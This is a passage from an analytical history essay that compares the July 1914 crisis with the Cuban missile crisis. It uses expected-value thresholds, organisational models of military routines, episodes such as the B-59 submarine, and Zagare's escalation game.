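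Moltke's pessimism should have made him more cautious, but it did not, because he was even more pessimistic about peace. The formula can include this. If a government expects peace to cost it s, then waiting costs p × b + (1 − p) × s on average, and the threshold becomes

(a − s)/(b − s).

The figures below are again only illustrative.

| Expectation | a | b | s | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
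| Short war, peace costs nothing | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Long war, peace costs nothing | 70 | 80 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Long war now, or probably a worse one later | 70 | 80 | 65 | 0.33 |
| Nuclear war, peace costs nothing | 95 | 100 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Nuclear war, or a serious political defeat | 95 | 100 | 20 | 0.94 |

Someone who expected a long war would need to be 88 per cent sure of an enemy attack before striking first. If he also thought peace would only lead to a worse war in 1917, he would need to be just 33 per cent sure. A general who knew the war might be terrible could therefore still want to start it.

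In 1962 a bad peace was much better than a nuclear war. Missiles in Cuba would have embarrassed Kennedy, alarmed American allies and perhaps encouraged Khrushchev to move against Berlin, but American cities were already within range of Soviet weapons. Even a large political defeat would barely have changed the threshold for striking first. Reasoning like Moltke's did come up, however. Robert Kennedy recalled a consensus in ExComm that if the Soviet Union was ready to fight a nuclear war over Cuba, the United States might as well have the showdown then as six months later.

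Leaders in 1962 could also be more certain about what war would do, which political scientists call the "crystal ball" effect of nuclear weapons. Leaders in 1914 could disagree about whether a war would last six weeks or two years, and a government that had fallen behind in armaments could still hope for luck on the battlefield. Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew about Hiroshima, and said during the crisis that a nuclear war would be a disaster for everyone.

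### A structure that favoured restraint

The main alternative to better leadership as an explanation for the peace in 1962 is nuclear fear, which is also a structural explanation. If almost any competent president would have been afraid of losing several cities, the peaceful ending is not evidence that leaders can resist structural pressure. They may have been under pressure to settle, unlike the leaders of 1914, whom structural pressure pushed towards war.

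A structural theorist can also find a reason in the ExComm records, independent of the outcome, to think war was less likely in 1962 than in 1914. McNamara made his support for an air strike depend on the state of the missiles days before anyone knew how the crisis would end.

But fear of nuclear war did not prevent the crisis. Khrushchev knew how destructive such a war would be and sent the missiles anyway, partly because the Soviet Union was so far behind in nuclear weapons. Kim and Martín mention other confrontations that nuclear weapons did not prevent, including the Chinese-Soviet border fighting of 1969, Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982 and the war between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. None of these became a nuclear war. Governments that have nuclear weapons, or face an opponent that does, evidently still take serious risks as long as they think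 they can keep the fighting limited.

American superiority may also have made Kennedy bolder. Kahan and Long suggest that he was more willing to risk a nuclear exchange because the United States would have suffered less from one than the Soviet Union. On 27 October his brother told the Soviet ambassador that if Moscow did not commit by the next day to removing the bases, the United States would remove them. Kahan and Long consider this an ultimatum, even though it came with an offer to withdraw the missiles from Turkey. They add that the United States was also much stronger in conventional forces around Cuba, and one senior American general was convinced that this made Khrushchev give way. If so, peace in 1962 depended partly on the Soviet Union being too weak to fight in the Caribbean, and fear of nuclear war explains less of the outcome.

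A structural explanation has the most trouble accounting for the advisers who still wanted to attack. Taylor, Bundy and the others were intelligent men who knew about the Soviet weapons. Their argument even relied on nuclear fear, since an air strike looked fairly safe if Khrushchev was too frightened to respond. Before he changed his mind, Rusk had said that he could not see the Soviet Union retaliating with nuclear weapons, because that would start a general nuclear war. Taylor expected only some conventional bombing in reply.

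Advisers do not have a president's responsibility, and some of them might have been more careful in Kennedy's place. Still, experienced officials who faced the same weapons and had the same intelligence made opposite recommendations. Nuclear fear can explain why nobody in ExComm wanted a nuclear war, but it does not explain why Kennedy chose the blockade over a conventional strike that several of his advisers thought would not lead to nuclear war. Their confidence depended on Khrushchev controlling the missiles in Cuba, and McNamara had pointed out at the first meeting that nobody in Washington knew whether he did.

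## Military routines and what leaders did not control

McNamara feared that a local commander might fire the missiles in Cuba without orders. More generally, thousands of people carry out leaders' orders, following plans and habits that the leaders did not choose and may not know about. Organisational explanations of war start from the gap this creates between orders and actions.

A large military plan is hard to change at short notice. According to HistoryNet, moving one German army corps in 1914 took 6,010 railcars in 280 trains. Working out such a timetable took about a year, so a general staff could keep only one or two plans up to date. Staffs also kept their plans secret, so a minister might discover only during a crisis that nobody had prepared the step he wanted. If he asked for it anyway, his generals would tell him that an improvised mobilisation was more dangerous than the planned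 one.

The German mobilization order of 1 August 1914 shows how little a leader had to specify. In it, the Kaiser told the army and navy to prepare for war according to the existing plans and named the first day of mobilization (German History in Documents and Images, *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*).

Levy (1986), in *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War*, distinguishes military plans that independently cause war from plans that only reflect policy. If a government has already decided to fight, its plan explains how the war began but not why. A rigid plan is an independent cause only if it stops leaders from doing something they wanted to do and its rigidity comes from the army's own habits. A country with enemies on two sides would have few good options under any general staff, so its situation explains that lack of options better than the army's habits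 do.

Herwig, Trachtenberg and a 2020 post on the blog *El labrador y la serpiente* all deny that military timetables forced governments into war in 1914. The post adds that no government mentioned such a timetable when it made its decision. That claim is too strong for Russia, where the generals' objections to partial mobilisation helped bring about general mobilisation.

### Russia's missing plan

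On 24 July Sazonov proposed mobilising only the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan military districts. He wanted to threaten Austria-Hungary without alarming Germany. Nikolai Yanushkevich, who had been chief of the general staff for only a few months, agreed, but his mobilisation experts then told him a partial mobilisation would not work.

The Russian army had prepared only for a general mobilisation. The Warsaw district, in Russian Poland, bordered both Germany and Austria-Hungary, so including it in a partial mobilisation would alarm the Germans and leaving it out would weaken the front against Austria-Hungary. Reservists and trains also crossed from one district to another. If Russia mobilised only four districts and Germany then entered the war, the staff would have to begin a general mobilisation with men and trains in the wrong places. A partial mobilisation could therefore leave Russia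 weaker against Germany, its more dangerous enemy.

Tsar Nicholas II approved a general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Wilhelm, and ordered a partial one instead. The next day Sazonov, whom the generals had by now convinced, persuaded him to order general mobilisation after all. Yanushkevich had said that once he had the order he would smash his telephone so that nobody could reach him to cancel it.

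Allison used this episode to illustrate his theory. In his view, the tsar could choose only between full mobilisation and none, and if he had understood what full mobilisation would set off, he would have realised he was choosing war.

The Russian plan comes closest of the 1914 plans to passing Levy's test, because the tsar and his foreign minister wanted a limited step and the army had not prepared one. But a workable partial mobilisation might not have kept the peace. Austria-Hungary would probably have mobilised its whole army in reply, and Germany would then have had to decide whether to support Austria-Hungary. A better Russian plan might have given diplomats a few more days, but it would not have changed what the leaders in Vienna wanted.

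### The Kaiser and Moltke

On 1 August the German ambassador in London mistakenly reported that Britain would guarantee French neutrality. Delighted, Wilhelm called Moltke back and told him to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions, and that troops sent east would arrive as a disorganised mob without supplies. Wilhelm replied that Moltke's uncle would have given him a different answer.

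A railway general, Hermann von Staab, learned of this conversation after the war and took it as an insult to his department. He wrote a book with charts to try to prove Moltke wrong. According to Weapons and Warfare, Staab calculated that if given notice on 1 August, he could have sent four of the seven western armies east by 15 August. German railway staff practised for such disruptions every year by rerouting trains around imaginary broken bridges and cut lines.

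Staab was defending his department's reputation, and he had years to work on a problem that Moltke had to answer on the spot. His charts also cover only the trains, and the armies would still have needed supplies and a plan of attack when they arrived. HistoryNet criticises Moltke for not telling the Kaiser that an eastern plan existed, but the general staff had stopped updating that plan in 1913. Staab may well have been right that the trains could run, and Moltke right that the army would not have been ready to fight.

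Moltke had another objection, unrelated to timetables. Historydraft's *Wrong Information* recounts his warning that the French could attack Germany from behind. The Strategy Bridge's *A Re-Examination of the Schlieffen Plan*, drawing on the political scientist Jack Snyder, notes that the German plan rested on the assumption that France and Russia would fight together. France had promised to support Russia, so this was a reasonable reading of the alliances and not just a habit of the staff. By Levy's standard, the plan largely reflected Germany's situation and how its government saw that situation.

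Moltke had also argued for mobilisation himself, in a memorandum he sent the chancellor on 29 July. *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* treated a war on two fronts as inevitable. When Moltke said that a change of plan was impossible, Wilhelm could not tell how much of this was railway expertise and how much was Moltke's opinion of what Germany ought to do.

Wilhelm could still stop the army. He ordered it to stay out of Luxembourg while he waited for news from London. A small detachment crossed the border and seized a railway station before the order reached it, then withdrew. Late that evening King George V telegraphed that there had been a misunderstanding, and Wilhelm told Moltke he could do as he liked. The attack in the west went ahead because the British offer did not exist, so we don't know what would have happened if it had been real.

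### Allison's model and the blockade

Allison wanted to show that routines matter even when a small group of leaders thinks hard about a single problem. He explained the American blockade in three ways. On his rational model, the blockade was a middle course between doing nothing and attacking, and it left the next move to Khrushchev. On his bureaucratic-politics model, it resulted from bargaining among officials with different jobs and interests. His organisational-process model concerns how large organisations, acting by routine, supply leaders with information, determine which options are ready, and carry out whatever the leaders choose.

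Allison's example of the first is the discovery of the missiles. An agent in Cuba saw the rear of a strategic missile on 12 September, but such reports usually took nine to twelve days to reach Washington. On 19 September the American intelligence chiefs concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. On 4 October officials decided to send a U-2 over the west of the island, but the flight did not happen until ten days later. Allison blamed the delay on a dispute between the Air Force and the CIA over whose pilots should fly.

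Later research makes this example less convincing. Morgan, drawing on the work of Max Holland and David Barrett, traces the late discovery of the missiles to a small group of senior officials under Bundy. They stopped the regular flights over central Cuba on 10 September because a U-2 had just strayed over Soviet territory and China had shot down another. Cloudy weather then delayed the October flight for several days. Much of the delay that Allison attributed to routine therefore came from a cautious decision by senior officials and from bad weather.

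Allison's account of the air strike suggests that routines can also prevent a war. Some advisers wanted a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone. Air Force planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, and nobody studied the smaller strike carefully in the first week. American manuals classed the missiles as mobile, so planners assumed they would have to bomb a wide area. In the second week, analysts worked out that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days, so the limited strike became an option again. If Allison is right, the Air Force's routines kept the most tempting form of attack out of consideration when many of Kennedy's advisers wanted to attack.

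The Navy had its own views on how to run a blockade. Kennedy told it to stop ships closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time. According to published accounts, the Navy complied, but Allison doubted it. An American destroyer boarded the freighter *Marcula* 180 miles from Nassau on the morning of 26 October, after following it since the previous evening. Allison calculated that the destroyer must have started from the original line, 500 miles from Cuba, though he admitted that his reconstruction was partly speculative.

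McNamara also went to question Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, about how the Navy would carry out its orders. In Allison's version, the admiral waved a manual in his face and told him to go back to his office. Morgan, relying on McNamara's deputy, who was there, also describes an angry outburst but adds that McNamara got what he wanted. From then on, an officer briefed him every half hour. A civilian leader could control the details, but he had to know what to ask about.

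### The missile sites

Soviet routines helped American analysts recognise the missile sites. In *Essence of Decision*, Allison argues that Soviet crews built the sites much as they did at home, with little attempt to hide them. Sources that became available later point to another organisational failure. An essay by the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, whose opening appears in Bunk's *Blundering on the Brink*, describes General Igor Statsenko, the commander of the missile division, flying over Cuba in July 1962 and noticing how few palm trees there were. The trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered only a sixteenth of the ground, according to the excerpt Vandenbroeck reproduces. Statsenko and his colleagues told their superiors that the missiles could not be hidden there, but the warning never reached Khrushchev.

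Statsenko's report from December 1962 supports part of this account. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute at George Washington University that published a translation, notes that he criticised the planners' reconnaissance and camouflage. Khrushchev took the risk of sending the missiles to Cuba partly because he believed he could keep them secret until they were ready, although some of his officers already knew that he could not.

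### From barracks to battlefield

In Allison's model, leaders struggle with organisations that stick to their routines. Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, worries more about what happens when peacetime routines break down. In barracks, soldiers have reliable contact with distant superiors and get promoted for following regulations. When they expect an attack, they think about survival and listen more to the officers beside them than to headquarters. Leaders therefore lose control at the most dangerous moment. Glaeser considers this a predictable effect of sending troops into the field, so he objects to calling the results accidents. He adds that Kennedy and Khrushchev each assumed the other still controlled his forces, so each was likely to mistake a local officer's action for a deliberate move by the other leader.

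The events of 27 October fit his argument to different degrees, and the shootdown of the U-2 over Cuba fits it well. Soviet troops had spent a sleepless night expecting an invasion. Their commander, General Issa Pliyev, had ordered them not to fire without his confirmation. But when a battery tracked the aircraft, his officers could not reach him, and his deputy gave permission. Air-defence crews had also learned in training that bombers usually follow reconnaissance aircraft. The Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, later called the decision too hasty but punished nobody. Kennedy did not retaliate, although he and his advisers assumed that the order had come from Moscow.

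Allison's model better explains the other U-2, which strayed over Soviet territory on its way back to Alaska. The plane was on a scheduled flight to the North Pole to collect air samples from Soviet nuclear tests, and nobody had cancelled it despite the crisis. Soviet fighters tried to intercept the plane, and the American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. The next day Khrushchev told Kennedy that such a plane could look like the start of an attack.

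### What happened on B-59

The evidence about the submarine B-59 is more contested. It was one of four Soviet submarines that had left for Cuba on 1 October, each with a nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. On 27 October American ships found B-59 and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives used as a signal to surface. The Americans had sent Moscow a description of the procedure. Peace News states that B-59 had received it, but Morgan knows of no evidence that it reached any of the captains. When the ships dropped the charges, the submarine's batteries were almost empty and crew members were fainting from the heat.

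American deck logs published by the National Security Archive establish when the ships met. John Peterson, a retired American officer, has conceded that the charges may have sounded very different to the Soviet submariners below. The only accounts of what happened on board come from Soviet officers who spoke decades later.

| Witness | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov | Radio intercept officer on B-59 | While still submerged, Captain Valentin Savitsky shouted that they would attack, then calmed down, consulted two officers and surfaced |
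| Anatoly Leonenko | Torpedo officer on B-59 | After surfacing, Savitsky thought an American aircraft was attacking and ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared; Vasily Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw the Americans signal an apology and stopped him |
| Ryurik Ketov | Captain of another submarine | Similar to Leonenko's account, but a signalman blocked Savitsky's way down and the order never reached the torpedo officer |
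| Vasily Arkhipov | Chief of staff of the submarine brigade, on the tower | Savitsky was blinded and confused, and could have ordered a dive and treated the incident as war; no mention of a nuclear torpedo being prepared |

Orlov's account appears in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Peace News summarises Leonenko's account from a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, and the National Security Archive (2022) reports an interview with Ketov and the text of a 1997 talk by Arkhipov. Of the four, only Arkhipov saw what happened on the tower, but he had a reason to play it down, because he thought the story was part of a campaign to discredit the Soviet armed forces. The commanders also left the incident out of their draft report of December 1962.

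Orlov describes a consultation, whereas in a popular version, which Arms Control Wonk (2010) repeats, three officers voted and Arkhipov alone refused to fire. Savitsky probably called for the torpedo at least once, since Orlov, Leonenko and the ship's navigator all say so, but it is much less certain how close the crew came to firing it. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that poor communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

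### Nuclear weapons for the battlefield

The Soviet force also had 98 tactical nuclear warheads, which were meant for use against an invasion. Eighty were for cruise missiles, twelve for short-range rockets and six for bombers. McNamara learned about them only in 1992.

In September 1962 the Soviet defence ministry drafted an order allowing commanders in Cuba to use tactical nuclear weapons against an American attack if they lost contact with Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, later said that commanders had received the same permission orally. On 27 October Moscow sent a cable that categorically forbade them to use the weapons without its orders. The National Security Archive infers from this that Soviet leaders feared unauthorised use, and concludes that the commanders would almost certainly have fired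 the weapons at an American landing. This conclusion is plausible but hard to prove, since officers who had just received an explicit ban might have obeyed it.

Glaeser also imagines commanders firing the longer-range missiles at American cities before American bombs could destroy them. But as far as the Archive's researchers know, those missiles needed codes from Moscow, so the danger that worried McNamara on 16 October was probably smaller than he thought. An invasion would have exposed American troops to another danger, which he did not know about.

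### Did slack make the difference?

Military routines, and the breakdown of control over them, created danger in both crises, so they cannot explain why only one led to war. A more promising explanation is that leaders in 1962 had more time to think and more steps they could take back.

Kennedy could tighten or lift the blockade, or let a particular ship through, without disrupting the rest of his plans, and Khrushchev could turn his ships around. In 1914, the tsar had no such intermediate step that his generals thought workable. The state with the least flexible plan can also limit how long every other government has to negotiate. Germany's plan began with an attack on Liège, so once Germany mobilised, the other governments lost their time to negotiate too, even though their own armies could have waited.

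Some direct evidence suggests that time mattered. On the first evening, most of Kennedy's advisers favoured an air strike, and Kennedy afterwards thought he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had learned of the missiles a week later.

But the slack in 1962 was limited. Glaeser points out that American preparations imposed their own timetable, with bombing possible from about 29 October and an invasion a week later. Statsenko reported that all 24 of his launchers were ready to fire by 27 October. Waiting also gave the forces on alert more time to do something nobody had ordered. If, for illustration, each day carried a 3 per cent risk of an incident that would start a war, the risk would be 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17 per cent, over six days and about 60 per cent over thirty. Extra days help only as long as the chance of a settlement grows faster than the chance of an accident.

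Leaders in 1914 also had time that they chose not to use. Conrad told Berchtold that the Austro-Hungarian army could not invade Serbia in force until about 12 August, which left more than two weeks for negotiations after Serbia's reply. Berchtold declared war on 28 July anyway, partly to prevent the other powers from mediating. More flexible Russian and German plans would have given diplomats more time, which Berchtold did not want.

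## Reading the opponent: a game model of both crises

Berchtold had little reason to give diplomats more time if he thought Russia would stay out of the war. Beliefs of this kind are central to the political scientist Frank Zagare's explanation of both crises. He applies a single game to July 1914, October 1962 and the Bosnian crisis, in which Russia gave way in 1909. The players have the same moves available each time and want mostly the same things. Zagare attributes the different endings mainly to what each side believed about the other's willingness to fight.

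### The moves

The Asymmetric Escalation Game has two players. The challenger wants to change the existing situation and the defender wants to keep it. They move in turn:

1. The challenger makes a demand or does nothing.
2. If there is a demand, the defender concedes, responds in kind or escalates.
3. If the defender does not concede, the challenger either escalates or goes no further.
4. If the defender responded in kind and the challenger then escalated, the defender backs down or escalates too.

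| Outcome | How the players get there | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | No demand | Austria-Hungary leaves Serbia alone after the murder |
| Defender concedes | Demand, then concession | Russia accepts the annexation of Bosnia in 1909 |
| Limited conflict | Demand, response in kind, and the challenger stops | The bargain of October 1962 |
| Challenger wins | The challenger escalates and the defender backs down | Russia stands down in 1914 while Austria-Hungary crushes Serbia |
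| Defender wins | The defender escalates and the challenger backs down | Russia mobilises fully at once and its opponents give way |
| All-out conflict | Both escalate | The continental war of August 1914 |

A limited conflict in this sense need not involve fighting. If Austria-Hungary had accepted mediation after Russia's partial mobilisation, Zagare would count the outcome as a limited conflict.

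A player is "hard" if it would rather fight an all-out war than back down once the opponent has escalated, and "soft" otherwise. The defender can also be hard or soft about making a smaller stand. For example, a government might be willing to order a partial mobilisation but not to fight a great power, which makes it hard at the lower level and soft at the upper one. Each player knows its own type and has to guess the other's.

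*Explaining Limited Conflicts* (Kilgour and Zagare 2007) shows that if both players knew each other's type, the game would never end in a limited conflict or a war. The challenger would either make no demand or get what it demanded. On this model, the war of 1914 and the bargain of 1962 both happened because governments were unsure about each other.

### Three patterns of play

Zagare matches each crisis to an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which neither player could do better by acting differently and both revise their beliefs sensibly as they see what the other does. In all three of his equilibria, the challenger makes a demand and expects the defender to concede.

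Under the No-Response Equilibrium, the defender concedes because it is almost certain the challenger will fight. In 1909 the Russian foreign minister never doubted that Austria-Hungary and Germany were serious.

Zagare explains the Cuban missile crisis with the Constrained Limited-Response Equilibrium, in which some defenders respond in kind. This surprises the challenger, who infers that a defender willing to make a small stand is probably willing to make a large one. The challenger therefore stops, and the two sides bargain.

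July 1914 starts the same way, with a demand and a response firmer than the challenger expected. But under the Escalatory Limited-Response Equilibrium, the challenger decides that the defender has probably gone as far as it dares. The challenger may then escalate, and if it has guessed wrong, there is a war.

### When to press on

The step that separates war from settlement is what the challenger concludes after a firm response. Suppose that winning by escalation is worth 0.6 to the challenger, a limited conflict 0.4 and an all-out war 0. If the challenger puts the chance of counter-escalation at q, escalating is worth (1 − q) × 0.6 on average. This is more than the 0.4 it can have by stopping only if

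q < 1/3.

In Zagare's account, Vienna thought Russia was likely to back down, so its q was below the threshold. Khrushchev came to think the Americans would probably fight, so his q was above it.

More generally, if winning is worth V, a limited conflict L and a war W, the threshold is

(V − L)/(V − W).

Kilgour and Zagare give example values of 45, 40 and 25 for a hard challenger, which make the threshold one quarter. For a soft challenger, who values war at 0, the threshold is one ninth.

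Their values also determine when a challenger should make the demand. A concession is worth 100, the status quo 60 and a limited conflict 40. If the challenger intends to stop when it meets resistance, making the demand has a higher expected value than the status quo as long as the chance of resistance is below two thirds. A challenger can therefore have good reason to start a crisis even if it will quite likely have to settle.

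### The evidence for the two beliefs

In *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe*, Zagare (2009) gathers evidence that Austro-Hungarian leaders expected Russia to stand aside. The Italian ambassador in St Petersburg reported in mid-July that Vienna was capable of an irrevocable step against Serbia because it thought Russia would protest but not use force. The historian William Jannen concluded that the Austrians did not take the threat of Russian intervention seriously, and that even at the height of the crisis Berchtold believed he could keep Russia talking while the army defeated Serbia.

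Zagare cites a telegram that Conrad sent to Moltke on the night of 31 July, the day after Russia ordered general mobilisation. Conrad wrote that Vienna was "not sure yet whether Russia is merely threatening" and could not let itself be diverted from Serbia.

Zagare takes the Russian ministers' decision of 24 July, which allowed for partial mobilisation and further measures if necessary, as evidence that Russia was hard at both levels. But the partial mobilisation was an ambiguous warning, because Germany's foreign secretary had told the French and British ambassadors on 27 July that Germany would not mobilise if Russia mobilised only against Austria-Hungary.

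The evidence for Khrushchev comes from closer to the decision. When he sent the missiles, he expected the Americans either to discover them too late or to lack the will to respond forcefully. The blockade ended that expectation. At a meeting of the Presidium, the Soviet leadership, on 25 October, he argued that the missiles might have to go, because if Soviet forces fired, the Americans would fire too. He proposed asking them to promise in return not to invade Cuba. The next day he received reports that an American attack might come on the 27th, and he sent his first letter to Kennedy.

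Historians have not traced Khrushchev's change of mind to a single piece of information. On 27 October he added a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, which Zagare dismisses as haggling over details. But adding a demand was odd if he thought an attack was a day away. Perhaps he thought the danger had fallen again by then, or perhaps he thought getting the missiles out of Turkey was worth the extra risk.

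The Austrian evidence is weaker. Much of it is an outsider's report and later historians' judgements, and in his telegram Conrad expressed doubt about Russia rather than confidence that it would back down. If "not sure" meant anything close to even odds, a threshold of one third implies that Vienna should have stopped.

### What did Vienna want?

In Goertz and Levy's book, Levy instead concludes from the same conduct that Austria-Hungary preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace, as long as Britain stayed out. If he is right, the threshold disappears. With all-out war worth 0.5 instead of 0, escalating is worth at least 0.5 whatever Russia does, which is more than the 0.4 from a settlement. Berchtold would then have pressed on even if he had been certain that Russia would fight.

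Zagare objects that Levy infers Vienna's preference for a continental war over a settlement from its efforts to avoid mediation. Those efforts are equally consistent with a government that wanted only a local war and expected to get one. Inferring preferences from conduct and then using them to explain that conduct is also close to circular reasoning. Zagare therefore starts from general assumptions about what players want and tests them against the record.

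This doesn't settle the matter, because Zagare assumes the ranking that Levy disputes, which puts limited conflict above all-out war. He justifies it partly by the aim of assuming no more than necessary. If Austria-Hungary and Germany simply preferred a continental war, as the historian Fritz Fischer argued of Germany, the war needs no further explanation. Zagare therefore asks whether a milder assumption is enough to explain it. He shows that it is, though it could still be false.

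Some evidence counts against the idea that Vienna gave no serious thought to Russia. According to Levy, Conrad described a delayed Russian intervention as both the most difficult case and the most probable. Herwig writes more generally that the decision-makers of 1914 recognised the risks of their actions. Other evidence supports Zagare's view. Austria-Hungary kept talking to Russia until it declared war on 6 August, five days after Germany did. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, describes Berchtold before the murder as no keener than his predecessor on demands for an early war.

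The threshold allows a position between the two. Berchtold thought that a halt in Belgrade would solve little. If he valued such a settlement at 0.1 instead of 0.4, the threshold rises from one third to five sixths. He could then have considered Russian intervention more likely than not and still have pressed on, without preferring a continental war to a settlement. This would fit Conrad's estimate and his telegram. It would also mean that Vienna's dislike of compromise mattered at least as much as its reading of Russia, which Zagare's account treats as the main explanation.

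### Two players for six governments

Levy also criticizes earlier attempts to model July 1914 as a simple game because they reduced the crisis to two united coalitions, two options for each, a choice between war and peace, and a single round of decisions. Zagare's game has more options, two levels of conflict and a sequence of moves, but it keeps the two coalitions, with Austria-Hungary and Germany as the challenger and Russia and France as the defender.

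Zagare admits that treating each pair of allies as a single player does not entirely fit the facts. He defends it by arguing that each pair had agreed on a common line before Austria-Hungary declared war, and that France made none of the critical choices. He uses a separate model, in *After Sarajevo* (2009), for Germany's decision to give Austria-Hungary a free hand. But he has to drop the assumption of a single challenger at the most important point, after 29 July, when Germany and Austria-Hungary wanted different things from the next move. He explains the war by the fact that Austria-Hungary, not Germany, made that move.

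Zagare leaves Britain out of the game because he wants to explain only the continental war. He sides with Trachtenberg on why Bethmann Hollweg turned towards restraint, but if Levy is right that the British warning was the reason, the belief that changed in Berlin was about a country the game omits. The historian John Röhl gives an earlier example in *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), arguing that in December 1912 Germany had already decided to support Austria-Hungary in a war with Russia over Serbia when the threat of British intervention held it back at the last minute.

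The order of moves is a problem too. In the game, Austria-Hungary escalates and Russia then counter-escalates. But Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Austria-Hungary mobilised against Russia only the next day. Zagare counts Berchtold's refusal to compromise and the continued campaign against Serbia as the escalation. That is defensible, but one could also reasonably say that Russia escalated first and Austria-Hungary merely carried on. The tsar justified general mobilisation to Wilhelm partly by saying, mistakenly, that Austria-Hungary had already mobilised against Russia.

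Kilgour and Zagare deliberately leave Castro and the officers who acted without orders out of their game of the Cuban crisis. In their theory, the danger a player faces comes from the opponent's threats, and they see little evidence that Cold War leaders took chances with accidental war. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *'We Haven’t Got But One More Day'*, model the same crisis as brinkmanship, in which each side deliberately creates some risk of disaster to make the other give way. They argue that both sides lost control over that risk. The events of 27 October support them, because Khrushchev's belief about what Kennedy would do could not have stopped a Soviet battery from shooting down an American aircraft.

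### How much of the difference do beliefs explain?

Zagare sets himself the high standard of showing why each crisis could not have ended otherwise. He falls short for Bosnia, because a concession is the most likely ending under all three equilibria. He chooses the No-Response Equilibrium because it is the simplest and leaves no chance that Russia would resist.

For July 1914, even the equilibrium he chooses makes war unlikely. A defender who is unwilling to fight may still respond in kind as a bluff, hoping that the challenger will stop. If challengers always pressed on, nobody would bluff, so only defenders willing to fight would respond in kind, and pressing on would be a mistake. The equilibrium therefore requires challengers to press on only some of the time. Kilgour and Zagare's example values imply that challengers press on after one such response in four, and that one in four of the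 defenders who respond in kind would fight. War then follows one such response in sixteen. Other values would give other figures. The model shows how war was possible between governments that calculated sensibly, but it does not show that war was inevitable.

Zagare ranks the outcomes in the same order for 1914 and 1962, but the threshold also depends on how bad the worst outcome is, and nuclear weapons made that outcome much worse in 1962. If a nuclear war is worth −10 on the scale where winning is worth 0.6 and a limited conflict 0.4, the threshold falls to 0.2/10.6, or about 2 per cent. If Berchtold and Khrushchev had each put the chance that the opponent would fight at 20 per cent, Berchtold, with a threshold of one third, would have pressed on, and Khrushchev would have stopped.

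So the two men could have read their opponents the same way and still have acted differently. Khrushchev needed to conclude only that the United States might fight, not that it was likely to. Zagare also assumes that the challenger was hard in all three crises. For 1962, this would mean that Khrushchev preferred nuclear war to backing down if the United States escalated, which is difficult to believe.

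### Where the beliefs came from

The model takes each player's initial beliefs about the other as given and shows what follows from them. It can't explain why Vienna began with a low estimate of Russia's resolve, or why Khrushchev expected Kennedy to tolerate the missiles. After a firm response, the players revise their beliefs according to the rules of probability, but the revised beliefs still depend on the initial ones.

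Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, warns that a bad outcome does not prove a belief was unreasonable. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance has not necessarily made a mistake if it fails to happen. Russia had given way in the earlier crises, so Austro-Hungarian leaders had some grounds in early July for expecting it to do so again.

Jervis also notes that people sometimes form their beliefs to suit what they have already done, and that pessimism about the future can make leaders exaggerate their chances of winning now. This is a serious problem for Zagare's explanation. Zagare himself quotes the historian Samuel Williamson, who wrote that Berchtold and Conrad disregarded any information that might have required them to change their plans. If they doubted Russia's resolve because they had decided to fight Serbia, then the decision partly caused the belief that Zagare uses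 to explain it.

Whether Zagare's account is structural depends on how widely others would have shared these beliefs. The game describes the situation, but the same game can produce war, a bargain or no crisis at all. Zagare thinks Austria-Hungary might have made no demand if it had believed Russia was ready both to respond and to fight. The explanation is structural if almost any competent ministers in Vienna would have doubted Russia's readiness, but closer to a leadership explanation if those doubts were peculiar to Berchtold and his circle.

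The initial expectation looks structural, since Berlin and Vienna shared it and the recent past supported it, but Vienna's failure to abandon it looks less structural. Zagare's best evidence is that the two governments drew opposite conclusions from Russia's partial mobilisation. That contrast is doubtful for 29 July, because Bethmann Hollweg at first described the Russian measures as far from meaning war. It is much clearer on 31 July, when the German government took Russia's general mobilisation seriously enough to send an ultimatum, while Conrad was still wondering whether Russia was bluffing.

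## Stress, time and misperception measured in the documents

Zagare's evidence for what leaders in Vienna believed is thin. Since the early 1960s, political scientists and psychologists have tried to measure such beliefs through content analysis, coding large numbers of documents by fixed rules. Many wanted to test the idea that danger and lack of time distort judgement. On this view, leaders under stress overestimate the other side's hostility and overlook some of their own options, and their reactions then alarm the other side. If almost anyone in their position would react this way, stress belongs in a structural explanation.

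### Hostility and violence in 1914

A group at Stanford University started with July 1914 because governments had published so many documents from it. In *Violencia y hostilidad*, Holsti, Brody and North used texts that the top decision-makers of Britain, France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary had signed between 27 June and 4 August. Coders split the texts into single perceptions, recording who perceived which actor as doing what to whom. They found more than 5,000 perceptions, of which 986 expressed hostility between the two coalitions. Judges rated the intensity of each from 1 to 9. The researchers also collected 354 military events from newspapers and histories and rated how violent they were.

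The researchers then divided the crisis into twelve periods with equal amounts of documentation, so that 3 to 16 July counted as one period and 28 July alone as another. Two coalitions over twelve periods gave 24 observations. Hostility and violence had a correlation of 0.64, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Frustration was also correlated with violence, at 0.42, but this relation disappeared once they allowed for hostility and the other feelings they had measured.

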